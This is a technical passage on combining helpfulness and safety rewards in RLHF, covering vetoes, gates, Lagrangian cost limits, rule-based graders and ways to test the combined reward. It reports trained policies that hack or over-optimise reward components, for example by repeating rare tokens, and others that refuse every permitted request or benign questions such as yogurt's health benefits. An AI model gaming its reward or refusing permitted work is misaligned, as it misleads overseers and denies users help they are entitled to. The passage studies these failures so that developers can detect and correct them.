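Writing a good set of rules takes expertise, but Wang and Xiong (2025) automate the process in *AUTORULE*. They gave DeepSeek-R1 a set of 256 answer pairs, with the preferred answer in each pair marked, and asked it to explain each preference step by step. The model then extracted rules from each explanation and merged duplicates, leaving 1–2% of the original number. During training, a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, checks whether an answer satisfies each rule. The rule reward is the share of rules satisfied, between 0 and 1.

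Wang and Xiong set the scale by hand. To bring the share to about the same size as the reward model score, they multiply it by 10 and subtract 7.5, then add the result to that score. The 7.5 cancels in the advantages, so only the factor of 10 affects training. With 20 rules, for example, each rule would be worth half a point of reward model score.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with both a reward model and the extracted rules won 21.6% of comparisons against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which adjusts for answer length. Training with the reward model alone gave 15.1%, and the best baseline reached 16.8%. On UltraFeedback, the dataset that supplied the rules, the gain over the best baseline was only about one point. The checker passes an answer on a rule only if the answer is also concise, so some of the gain on AlpacaEval may come from rewarding brevity instead of the extracted rules.

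The checker is also fairly noisy. When Wang and Xiong asked it the same question 100 times with random sampling, about one reply in six differed from its majority verdict. They regard this as good consistency. Averaging over many rules reduces random error, but OpenAI's results with small graders are a reason to check the checker's accuracy against human labels too.

### When a rule should disagree with the raters

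Wang and Xiong derive their rules from preferences and test the rules by how often they agree with preferences. Li, Chen and colleagues also justify ENCORE by its agreement with human choices, although its weights don't use those choices directly. Agreement is a sensible test for a rule meant to predict what people like, but it can fail badly when the rule is meant to correct those preferences.

Some annotators who ranked replies about self-harm for OpenAI favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users in other countries. Suppose annotators choose the reply with the US number in 60% of such pairs. A rule against giving it would match their choices only 40% of the time and look worse than chance, even if it followed the policy perfectly. Weights fitted to those choices would reward answers for breaking the rule. OpenAI's target ranking comes from the written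 policy, so the rule's weight gets the right sign whatever the annotators chose.

A rule that disagrees with raters isn't necessarily right. Li, Gao and colleagues used their method to relabel pairs from Anthropic's human preference data, then trained reward models on each set of labels. With 5,000 pairs, the model trained on rule labels scored 93.7% on RewardBench's safety tasks, and the one trained on human labels scored 91.2%. But on safe requests that deserve an answer, the rule-label model scored 89.6% and the human-label model 94.0%. The rules may have corrected labels from raters who were too lenient about harmful requests, but they also introduced errors that the raters hadn't made.

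A developer can separate these cases with a small set of answers labelled by people who know the policy well, as OpenAI did with 518 answers. The developer uses those labels to test whether the grader applies a rule correctly, and takes the ranking from the policy itself. Ordinary human preferences can then supply the helpfulness score, since what people like is closer to what the developer wants to measure there.

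## Making safety a condition instead of a term in the sum

When a developer adds a safety score to a helpfulness score, enough helpfulness can make up for a violation. Suppose an answer that breaks a safety rule has a helpfulness score of 2, and a safe answer to the same prompt has −0.5. The safe answer ranks higher only if the penalty for the violation exceeds 2.5. A penalty of 3 gives totals of −1 and −0.5, so training favours the safe answer by a margin of only 0.5.

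As with the fitted rule weights, that order may not last once training produces higher-scoring answers. A violating answer with a helpfulness score of 4 would total 1 after the 3-point penalty and rank first. If the rule checker also misses half of the violations of a certain kind, their average penalty is only 1.5.

A huge penalty creates its own problem if training adds the scores before normalising them, because one extreme total leaves the other normalised scores close together. If one of eight answers loses 100 points for a violation, a one-point difference in helpfulness between two safe answers shrinks to about 0.03. The policy learns to avoid the violation but learns almost nothing about which safe answer is best.

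### Normalised safety scores and a hard veto

Normalising each score separately prevents the helpfulness scores from dominating simply because they are larger, but it also limits the safety score. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to this method for that reason. They trained a language model to act as a carer in conversations with a simulated dementia patient. An AI judge marked each conversation for serious violations, such as agreeing that a patient who has already taken some pills should take another. Four other scores covered progress on the care task, the carer's manner, the patient's final state, and changes in the patient's distress and resistance.

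With GDPO's normalisation, a conversation that contains a violation can still have a positive advantage if its other scores are high. The model produces ten conversations for each scenario. If only one contains a violation, its normalised safety score is −3, and the other four scores need to average more than 0.75 to outweigh it. If five contain violations, each has a safety score of −1, and an average above 0.25 is enough. The penalty therefore shrinks as violations become more common, whereas a safety policy should make it grow.

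Song and colleagues replaced the safety score with a veto:

advantage = performance advantage, if the conversation has no violation

advantage = −16, if it has one.

They also converted each performance score to a rank between −1 and 1. The performance advantage is the sum of five of these ranks, so it lies between −5 and 5. A conversation with a violation therefore ranks below every conversation without one, however good the rest of the care was.

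Claude Opus 4.7 judged the trained models on 200 new scenarios. Adding only the veto to the GDPO version cut the share of conversations with violations from 7.6% to 2.8%, while care quality fell from 0.74 to 0.72. In a version that also used ranks and turn-by-turn rewards, the veto cut the share from 6.8% to 2.1% and left care quality at 0.82. Some violations remained because the veto changes the training signal but can't block an answer.

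Some of the improvement might have come from making safety count for more, rather than from making it a veto. The GDPO version gave the normalised safety score the same weight as each of the other scores, and the ablation didn't include a heavier weight.

### Switching to the safety score

Meta used a different rule for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. Its helpfulness and safety models both gave scores between 0 and 1, and Meta used only one of the two scores for each answer:

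reward = safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the safety score was below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise.

Meta then converted the reward r to log(r / (1 − r)) and standardised the result. It found that this rescaling made training more stable and balanced the reward against the KL penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point.

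An answer with a safety score of 0.10 and a helpfulness score of 0.90 gets 0.10, so its helpfulness doesn't count. But the switch doesn't rank every unsafe answer below every safe one. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets 0.14, which is higher than the 0.05 given to a perfectly safe but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05.

The switch also ignores much of the information in the scores. On untagged prompts, safety scores of 0.16 and 0.99 have the same effect. On tagged prompts, helpfulness has no effect, so the reward doesn't discourage a needless refusal unless the safety model gives it a low score. The 0.15 threshold also missed 45% of the unsafe answers in Meta's safety test set, although 89% of the answers below it were unsafe. The tags presumably caught some of the ones it missed. The rule is now mostly of historical interest, though few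 large developers have published theirs in this much detail.

### Giving one reward only when another passes

A gate makes one reward depend on another. *GDPO* tested one in its mathematics experiments, where moderate changes in weight had failed to give correctness priority over length. The experiments used DeepSeek-R1-7B with a 4,000-token limit, and the two rewards started with equal weights. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

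The researchers argue that staying short is much easier than being correct, so the model learns it first whatever the weights are. Normalisation probably contributes too. When all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length. If training adds the rewards before normalising them, the weight on length cancels, just as the coefficient did in Wang's household game. If it normalises them first, a lower weight weakens the push towards short answers, but the 16 wrong answers still provide no push towards correctness.

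The gate gave the length reward only to correct answers:

| Answer | Plain sum | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

In the plain sum, a wrong short answer ties with a correct long one. With the gate, every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and a problem on which all the answers are wrong adds nothing to the update. The results on AIME were:

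| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Add first, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Normalise first, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Add first, with the gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Normalise first, with the gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last version was more accurate than the untrained model. On the four other benchmarks, adding the gate to the normalise-first version changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. With the gate, the weight on length was also useful again, and lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

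A gated length reward also rewards correctness, since wrong answers can't earn it. That extra weight on correctness may explain some of the gain, although *GDPO* reports that the gate also worked better than giving correctness a larger relative weight. Correctness and length serve here as examples of a high and a low priority, and neither is a safety signal. Both could also be checked almost exactly, whereas a safety grader makes many more mistakes.

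A developer who gates helpfulness on safety also has to choose the value for a failed check carefully. If violating answers get 0, the one in the opening example still scores higher than the safe answer, which keeps its −0.5. This can't happen with a length reward, which is never negative. But a preference-trained reward model has no fixed zero, so violations need a value below anything a safe answer can get, such as the −16 in the dementia experiment.

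### Cancelling rewards earned by an exploit

A milder veto removes the benefit of a violation without adding a punishment. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used one to train models that generate images from written prompts. Their preference reward came from a model trained on about five million human votes. An AI judge supplied a second reward for including what the prompt asked for and, on prompts that called for strict adherence, a third for leaving out anything else.

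The researchers examined 205 failures of their first trained model and found two recurring faults. It added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it made images look like photographs when the prompt asked for another style. They wrote detectors for both. When a detector finds a fault that matters for the prompt, the veto changes the normalised preference score to

min(preference score, 0).

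An image with the fault loses any positive preference score and keeps a negative one. A clean image gains nothing. The researchers compared this with adding the detectors' verdicts as another reward, using either of two preference models. Gemini-3.5-flash judged how often each trained model's images beat the untrained model's:

| Use of the detectors | With the researchers' preference model | With PickScore, a public one |
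|---|---|---|
| Verdicts added as another reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Veto on every prompt | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| Veto only where the fault matters | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| No detectors | 64.2% | 58.1% |

Adding the verdicts was the worst option with both preference models. Ban and colleagues argue that a model can learn to satisfy the detectors just to earn the extra reward, and that the veto prevents this. The case for having a veto at all is weaker, because the model trained without detectors did slightly better overall. The differences are about a point, from a single training run each, so they could easily be noise. The veto did change where the model won, with clean text accounting for 9% of its wins, compared with 3% for the model without detectors. Averaging the two models' weights gave the best results (66.0% and 62.6%).

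This veto wouldn't be enough for serious harm, because a vetoed answer with a preference score of 2 drops to 0, which still ranks above a clean answer with −0.5. The veto suits faults like garbled text, where the aim is to keep the reward model from rewarding the fault.

### Limiting average harm

A constraint lets the developer choose how much harm is acceptable, and training then finds the penalty that keeps harm within that limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied this to language models. Its annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed more often on the separate questions (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than on a single overall preference (61.7%).

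The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model in the usual way. The safety data trained a cost model, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. Write c(A) for the cost of answer A. The loss on one pair is the preference loss

−log σ(c(more harmful) − c(less harmful))

plus, for each of the two answers, −log σ(c(A)) if it is unsafe or −log σ(−c(A)) if it is safe. The extra terms push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. They supply the fixed zero that comparisons alone can't.

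Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. They limited the average instead, and maximised

average reward − λ × (average cost − limit).

The Lagrangian method enforces the limit on average cost through a multiplier, λ, which can't be negative. While the average cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and harm is penalized more heavily. When the cost falls below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. At any given moment the policy still learns from a weighted sum, with each answer scored as (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ), but unlike a fixed penalty, λ changes with the policy's behavior.

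The update rule is

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × (average cost − limit).

In their third round of training, Dai and colleagues started λ at 1, with α = 0.04 and a limit of −3. Suppose the average cost stays at −1, which is 2 above the limit. The first two updates are

ln λ = 0 + 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.080, so λ = 1.083

ln λ = 0.080 + 0.04 × 1.083 × 2 = 0.167, so λ = 1.181.

Suppose the violating answer from the opening example has a cost of 1 and the safe one a cost of −1. Without the shared division by 1 + λ, their scores are 2 − λ and −0.5 + λ, so the safe answer scores higher once λ exceeds 1.25. A third update at the same average cost raises λ to 1.30, which puts the safe answer ahead. If a violation with a helpfulness score of 4 appears later in training, λ must exceed 2.25 for the safe answer to score higher. Violations then become more common, which raises the average cost and increases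 λ again without anyone choosing a new penalty.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. On a test set of risky requests, crowdworkers judged 53.1% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. Human raters also found the final model much more helpful. But each round used new data, and from the second round the researchers added prompts written to elicit harmful answers from the current model, so the improvement wasn't all due to the constraint.

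A comparison with fixed penalties tests the constraint more directly. The researchers trained models on reward − ν × cost, with seven values of ν between 0.01 and 100. Values of at most 0.5 or at least 5 improved one goal but worsened the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the constraint. The test may be slightly unfair to the large values, because multiplying the cost by 100 also makes the KL penalty tiny by comparison. The constrained version avoids this by dividing by 1 + λ.

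All of this evidence comes from a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. Song and colleagues cite the method but don't include it in their 2026 baselines, so their results don't show whether a multiplier would have matched the veto.

### Putting safety first in the labels

A developer can also build the priority into preference data and avoid reinforcement learning altogether. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, start from pairs in which one answer is more helpful, and use safety labels to set how strongly the policy should favour it:

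| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Target preference for the more helpful one |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.5 |
| Safe | Safe | 1 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −0.5 |

An adjustable constant shifts all four targets, so two unsafe answers need not tie. Training minimises the squared difference between the policy's preference and a multiple of the target.

The researchers fine-tuned Mistral on public helpfulness and safety data. Their method scored 13.3 for helpfulness and 77.2 for harmlessness. DPO, a common method that trains a policy directly on preferences, scored 14.7 and 49.0 with a plain mixture of the data. Most of the improvement in harmlessness over DPO probably came from the loss function rather than from putting safety first, since IPO, an earlier method that also uses squared error, scored 13.2 and 74.1.

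The method doesn't entirely rule out buying back a violation either. Zhang and colleagues prove that, without the adjustable constant, it is equivalent to maximising

(answer's safety + average safety) × (answer's helpfulness + ½),

where every quantity lies between 0 and 1. Suppose 80% of the answers to a prompt are safe. The least helpful safe answer gets 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the most helpful unsafe one gets 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. A set of pairwise labels that favours safety in each direct comparison can therefore still give an unsafe answer the higher overall reward.

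### What strict conditions cost

A strict gate can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. Suppose only 1% of a policy's answers to a difficult prompt are safe, and all unsafe answers get the same reward. With 16 answers per prompt, there is an 85% chance that none is safe, and then the normalised advantages are all zero. If 5% are safe, the chance is still 44%. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a model that had already been trained on example conversations and committed violations in only 14.1% of its own conversations. A developer with a less prepared model could start with a looser threshold and tighten it later.

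False alarms do more harm under a veto than in a sum. Suppose a good answer about medication has a performance advantage of 1, and the safety judge wrongly flags 10% of such answers. If the veto gives flagged answers an advantage of −16, the average advantage of these good answers is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 16 = −0.7. An evasive answer that the judge never flags might have an advantage of −0.5, so the policy would learn to be evasive about medication. The researchers saw a similar effect in the image experiment. When they applied the veto on every prompt, including those where the user wanted the supposed fault, the win rate fell from 63.5% to 55.9% with one preference model but hardly changed with the other.

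If the detector misses a violation, the answer keeps its full reward, so training favours whatever kinds of violation the detector is worst at finding. A stricter penalty can't fix this, because it applies only to violations the detector finds.

A limit on average cost has a different weakness, because safe answers can offset harmful ones. If answers to ordinary prompts have a cost of −6 and answers to risky prompts have a cost of 3, a mixture with two ordinary prompts for every risky one averages exactly −3 and meets the limit, even though the typical answer to a risky prompt is unsafe. Adding more ordinary prompts would lower the average further, and λ would fall. Setting a separate limit for each kind of prompt would prevent this but add more multipliers to manage.

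The multiplier can also oscillate. In the worked example λ had reached 1.30. If the average cost then drops to −4, the next update lowers λ to 1.23, and the violating answer ranks first again. The oscillation is made worse because each step is proportional to the current λ, so λ grows faster as it gets larger. If the average cost stayed 2 above the limit, λ would take ten updates to grow from 1 to 4 but only three more to pass 16. Dai and colleagues estimate the cost with a moving average, which smooths out noise but delays changes in λ. A smaller α reduces the overshoot, but the penalty then grows more slowly and violations persist for longer.

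All these methods except a plain ranking need a threshold that separates safe answers from unsafe ones. When Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on harmlessness comparisons alone, it ranked 69.5% of test pairs correctly but classified only 55.4% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe, and no cut-off worked. Adding safety labels raised classification accuracy to 95.6% in the first round. It was about 85% in the next two rounds, which used new models and harder prompts.

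This is a problem of calibration, or whether a score corresponds to a known chance of harm. With a calibrated cost model, a cost of −3 would mean a 5% chance that an answer is unsafe. A developer can check this by having people label a sample of answers with costs near −3. The check needs repeating as the policy changes, because the cost model may rate the new answers as safer than they are. Rescaling costs within each prompt would make the threshold meaningless, since a normalised score shows only whether an answer is more harmful than other answers to the same prompt.

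### When to keep a soft weight

A weighted sum works better when violations differ by degree and a developer would accept a small violation for a large benefit. For example, a slightly judgmental refusal is worse than a polite one, but no threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable tone. The fitted weights in OpenAI's safety rules handle such gradations well. A weighted sum is also safer when the grader is unreliable, because mistakenly deducting half a point does little damage. Hard conditions make most sense for a short list of serious violations that people can define clearly and a grader can recognise consistently.

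Song and colleagues combined a veto with a score. Talking to patients as if they were children lowered the model's score for manner, but good care could offset this within the same score. The veto covered only four kinds of serious violation: endorsing a patient's unsafe plan, permitting an unsafe act, proposing one, and coercing a patient who was already distressed.

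## Testing the combined reward

Fitted weights, vetoes and constraints all depend on guesses about what the policy will write and how the graders will score it. A developer can check some of those guesses before reinforcement learning starts by scoring a few thousand stored answers, which takes minutes. Some faults appear only during or after training. The early tests deserve most of the effort, because a fault found late can waste a whole training run. Mu and colleagues warn that problems with human safety labels often surface that late.

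### Accuracy by source and on disputed pairs

The first test measures the reward's accuracy on labels held out from training, separately for each source, because pooled accuracy mostly reflects whichever source supplied the most labels. If 900 of 1,000 held-out labels came from an AI judge, a reward that matched all 900 but only half of the other 100, which is chance level, would still score 95%.

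Separate accuracies still mix easy pairs with hard ones. When every signal prefers the same answer, any set of positive weights produces the same ranking, so scale matters only where the signals disagree. That can be most of the data. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, scored a model's answers with two reward models at a time and counted how often both put a pair in the same order. On prompts from Anthropic's public preference data, a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model agreed on 26% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. On the other 74%, the relative scale of the two scores decides which answer wins. (The two models measure different qualities, so neither need be wrong when they disagree.)

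The developer should therefore collect disputed pairs, ask people who know the policy well which answer ought to win, and report accuracy on those pairs separately. Suppose a developer doubles the weight on the AI ratings and retests the reward on 1,000 pairs:

| Held-out pairs | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 850 | 612 (72%) | 680 (80%) |
| Safety, sources agree | 100 | 90 (90%) | 92 (92%) |
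| Safety, sources disagree | 50 | 40 (80%) | 20 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 742 (74.2%) | 792 (79.2%) |

In this table, overall accuracy rises by five points while accuracy on disputed safety pairs falls below chance. The disputed pairs make up only 5% of the test set, so getting all of them wrong would lower overall accuracy by only four points. With 50 disputed pairs, the standard error on an accuracy of 80% is about 6 points. That is precise enough to detect the drop seen here, but not a fall from 80% to 75%.

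Before training the policy, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI checked their safety rules by counting how often a flawed answer outranked the ideal one. They left out comparisons between two flawed answers, so a reward that ranked working malware above a judgmental refusal would pass as long as both ranked below the polite refusal. Early in training, the policy may rarely write the ideal answer, and then the order of the flawed ones determines what it learns.

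### When the sources agree

Agreement between two signals is good evidence only if they make different mistakes. Suppose an AI judge and a model-graded rule are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 81% of answers and both wrong on 1%, so a shared verdict is right about 99% of the time. If they share half their errors, they are both right on 85% and both wrong on 5%, so a shared verdict is right about 94% of the time. If they share all their errors, a shared verdict is right 90% of the time, the same as either signal alone.

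The judge and the rule grader are likely to make some of the same errors when they run on the same language model or on models with similar training. For example, both might mistake a confident tone for accuracy. A developer who sends only disputed answers to people will miss these errors, so the trusted sample should also include some answers on which every signal agreed.

OpenAI's automatic evaluation, which reused the graders from training, shows how hard shared errors are to detect from outside. On the 790 unsafe prompts from real users, training with rules raised the share of answers without disallowed content over the helpfulness-only model by 27 percentage points when measured with those graders, 22 with OpenAI's moderation model, and 10 with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. The gain was probably largest with the graders because they were stricter on the helpfulness-only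 model's answers, not because they overrated the model they had helped train. The model trained on human safety data, whose reward didn't use the graders, shows nearly the same pattern, with gains of 30, 25 and 13 points.

Human labels need checking too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where one annotator had scored the same or nearly the same material more than once. One person rated a stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, three pairs of prompts had the same meaning in different words. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. (The paper's overall rate for PluriHarms, 36%, also counts pairs with different meanings, where a gap can be correct.)

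These inconsistencies didn't average out. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful than the rest, and dropping the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this may be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would produce a better reward model, so their result doesn't justify treating the stricter labels as correct.

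Developers can repeat some items in the trusted set to measure how consistently each person labels them. If a person's two verdicts on the same pair match 80% of the time, and the errors are random, each verdict reflects their settled view about 89% of the time. A reward that predicted that view perfectly would therefore match only about 89% of their labels. Repeats won't reveal that someone consistently reads "helpful" as "reassuring", so developers also have to ask annotators how they understood the question.

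### Changing one weight at a time

Next, the developer tries removing a signal, halving its weight and doubling its weight, and counts how many pairs of answers change order each time. If each signal has its own scorer, the developer only needs to add up the stored scores again, but a single reward model trained on mixed labels has to be retrained for each change.

For two independent scores with bell-shaped distributions, the expected results are:

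| Change | Both spreads equal | Spreads of 3 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the first score | 25% of pairs change order | 47% |
| Remove the second score | 25% | 3% |
| Double the second score's weight | 10% | 3% |
| Halve the second score's weight | 10% | 2% |

In the right-hand column, removing the first score produces an order that matches the original barely better than a random one would, while removing the second hardly changes the order. This is the same dominance as before, measured in rankings that a person can inspect. The developer should read a sample of the pairs that changed order, because the count doesn't show whether the new order is better. A rule that changes only 1% of rankings may be working as intended if those are the dangerous pairs.

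Removing one signal at a time can also understate the influence of signals that overlap. If two AI judges both favour long answers, removing either one changes few rankings because the other still favours them, so the developer should also test removing both together. A veto has no weight to halve, so the developer can instead move its threshold and check which answers it newly blocks or allows.

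### Accurate scores that barely differ

A reward can pass all these tests and still train a policy badly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 are therefore as accurate as scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. But nearly equal scores give the policy only a tiny gradient, as the bound in *RAGEN-2* implies.

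They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average variance of the reward among the starting policy's answers)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. The bound applies to progress on both the true reward and the reward used in training, however accurate the reward model is.

To test this, the team trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several rewards. A strong reward model stood in for human judgement and supplied the "true" reward. Five reward models learned from its preferences, using different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset, UltraFeedback. A sixth kept the true reward's order but squeezed the gaps. The team put all of them on a common scale first, so the variances below reflect how well each reward separates answers to the same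 prompt and not its unit:

| Reward | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's answers only | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Learned from half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Learned from UltraFeedback answers only | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| True order, squeezed gaps | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

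The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned reward models even beat training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. It correlated most strongly with an average of the two, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few rewards, and the negative one is largely due to the squeezed reward, which the team built to be accurate and slow.

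Razin and colleagues find that accuracy still matters. With longer training, the gains from an inaccurate reward level off sooner and can reverse. For methods that sample many answers and keep the highest-scoring one, a perfectly accurate reward model is always best, because these methods depend only on how the answers are ranked.

Of the trained models, the one trained only on UltraFeedback did best on UltraFeedback answers and worst on the policy's own (first and third rows of the table). Reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Developers should therefore sample several answers per prompt from the policy they are about to train, and measure the reward model's accuracy and spread on those answers.

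Public benchmarks can't show which reward model will work best for a particular policy, since they give each reward model the same score whatever policy it trains. Razin and colleagues used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores of 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4, to train several Pythia and Llama models. The best reward model varied with the policy. The lowest-scoring one produced the widest spread of rewards and the largest rise in its own reward, but that rise didn't carry over to the true reward. The benchmark was useful for spotting a poor reward model but not for choosing among decent ones. The true reward in this experiment was itself a reward model, not human judgment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the broader point that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with how good the resulting chatbot is.

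### Component scores during training

Once training starts, the policy writes answers that no held-out set contained. In over-optimisation, the policy earns more reward while its answers get worse by the standard the reward was meant to represent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a policy that repeats rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores.

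*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) established the usual way to measure overoptimisation. A "gold" reward model stands in for people, and researchers plot its score and the ordinary reward model's score as the policy moves away from its starting point. The study reports a similar relationship between the two scores for reinforcement learning and for picking the best of many answers. Larger policies performed better overall, but their gold score peaked at about the same distance from the start as that of smaller policies.

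The total of a combined reward can hide a fall in one of its components. Suppose that between steps 200 and 600 the AI judge's score rises by 2.3, the human-preference score falls by 0.5 and the rule score stays level. The total rises by 1.8, so a chart of the total looks like success. The developer should therefore log the raw score for each component. Scores normalised within each group during training always average zero, so their averages stay flat whatever the policy does.

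Verma mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and recommends checking the reward's components first when reward and evaluation diverge. The evaluation also needs enough questions to be reliable. In another of Verma's experiments, a ranking based on 36 test questions changed when the test grew to 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 questions and 2 with 500.

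Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied rewards built from several simpler reward models, each useful only up to some score, beyond which raising it makes answers worse. They found that correlation between the components significantly changes these thresholds. This could happen if, for example, two components both reward length, because training on one also raises the other. A limit that is safe when training on one signal alone may therefore be wrong once the signals are combined.

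Their remedy is to keep each reward model within its useful range by giving it a multiplier like the one in *Safe RLHF*. The multipliers also serve as the models' weights in the combined reward.

Finding the limits can take several training runs. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a single reward model by training policies with no KL penalty, plotting the results against a gold model, repeating this several times and keeping the most cautious limit. With three correlated signals, the search would have to vary them jointly. Moskovitz and colleagues also propose a version that looks for the limits within one run. Both approaches rely on a trusted score to set the limits, so an inaccurate score can produce poor limits.

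A cheaper check is to save the policy at intervals and have trusted people judge a sample of outputs from each checkpoint. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) used a similar test for rewards built from simple features such as length, repetition and relevance, checking whether the constructed reward and a gold reward rose together across evaluations. If a component keeps rising after the trusted score starts to fall, the policy is probably exploiting that component. The developer can then stop training, or return to an earlier checkpoint and repair the component.

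### Harm and over-refusal after training

A trained policy needs tests for both harm and over-refusal, because a policy that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the harm test. In OpenAI's first run on human safety data, the policy refused every permitted request in the evaluation set and scored perfectly on safety.

Mu and colleagues traced the failure to the labels. The annotators' instructions called for four varied answers to each prompt but didn't specify how many of the permitted requests should have a low-rated refusal, and only a third had one. The reward model was therefore trained on three times as many refusals with high ratings as with low ones. On permitted requests, it gave refusals almost the same average score as helpful answers, which made refusing an easy way to earn reward.

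The reward model's training data had too few comparisons in which a refusal lost. Safety data made up only 1% of the training data, so it didn't overwhelm the other signals by quantity. Rescaling wouldn't have fixed the problem, because multiplying all the reward model's scores by ten leaves refusals and helpful answers just as close relative to everything else. A lower loss weight on the safety data would have weakened correct refusals along with mistaken ones, and a higher weight would have strengthened the same preference for refusals.

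For every permitted request, OpenAI's researchers replaced one of the weaker answers with a refusal from a list of about 50. The next policy no longer refused everything. A developer could have caught the fault before training by tabulating the labels by type of request and answer, or by comparing the average scores of refusals and helpful answers on permitted requests.

The measured refusal rate also depends on which permitted requests are tested. The corrected policy refused 4.5% of 198 prompts from XSTest, a public set of safe requests that sound alarming, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The human evaluation added 85 permitted requests from real conversations that OpenAI's moderation model had flagged, and the policy refused 15.3% of the combined set. That implies it refused roughly 40% of the added requests, if people and the automatic classifier count refusals alike. Testing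 on XSTest alone would therefore have greatly underestimated how often the policy refuses permitted requests. Results also fluctuate between checkpoints, so Mu and colleagues averaged their scores over five checkpoints near the end of training.

Finally, the developer should score the policy's answers with reward models that weren't used in training. When Lee and colleagues did this, the ranking of methods stayed mostly the same, but one method that had done well under the training reward models fell far behind. They also found that policies trained to prioritise harmlessness on Anthropic's data refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness model used in training rewarded those refusals, while the one held out for testing penalised them. The problem didn't appear on BeaverTails, their other set of assistant prompts, because those requests are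 harmful and refusing them is correct.
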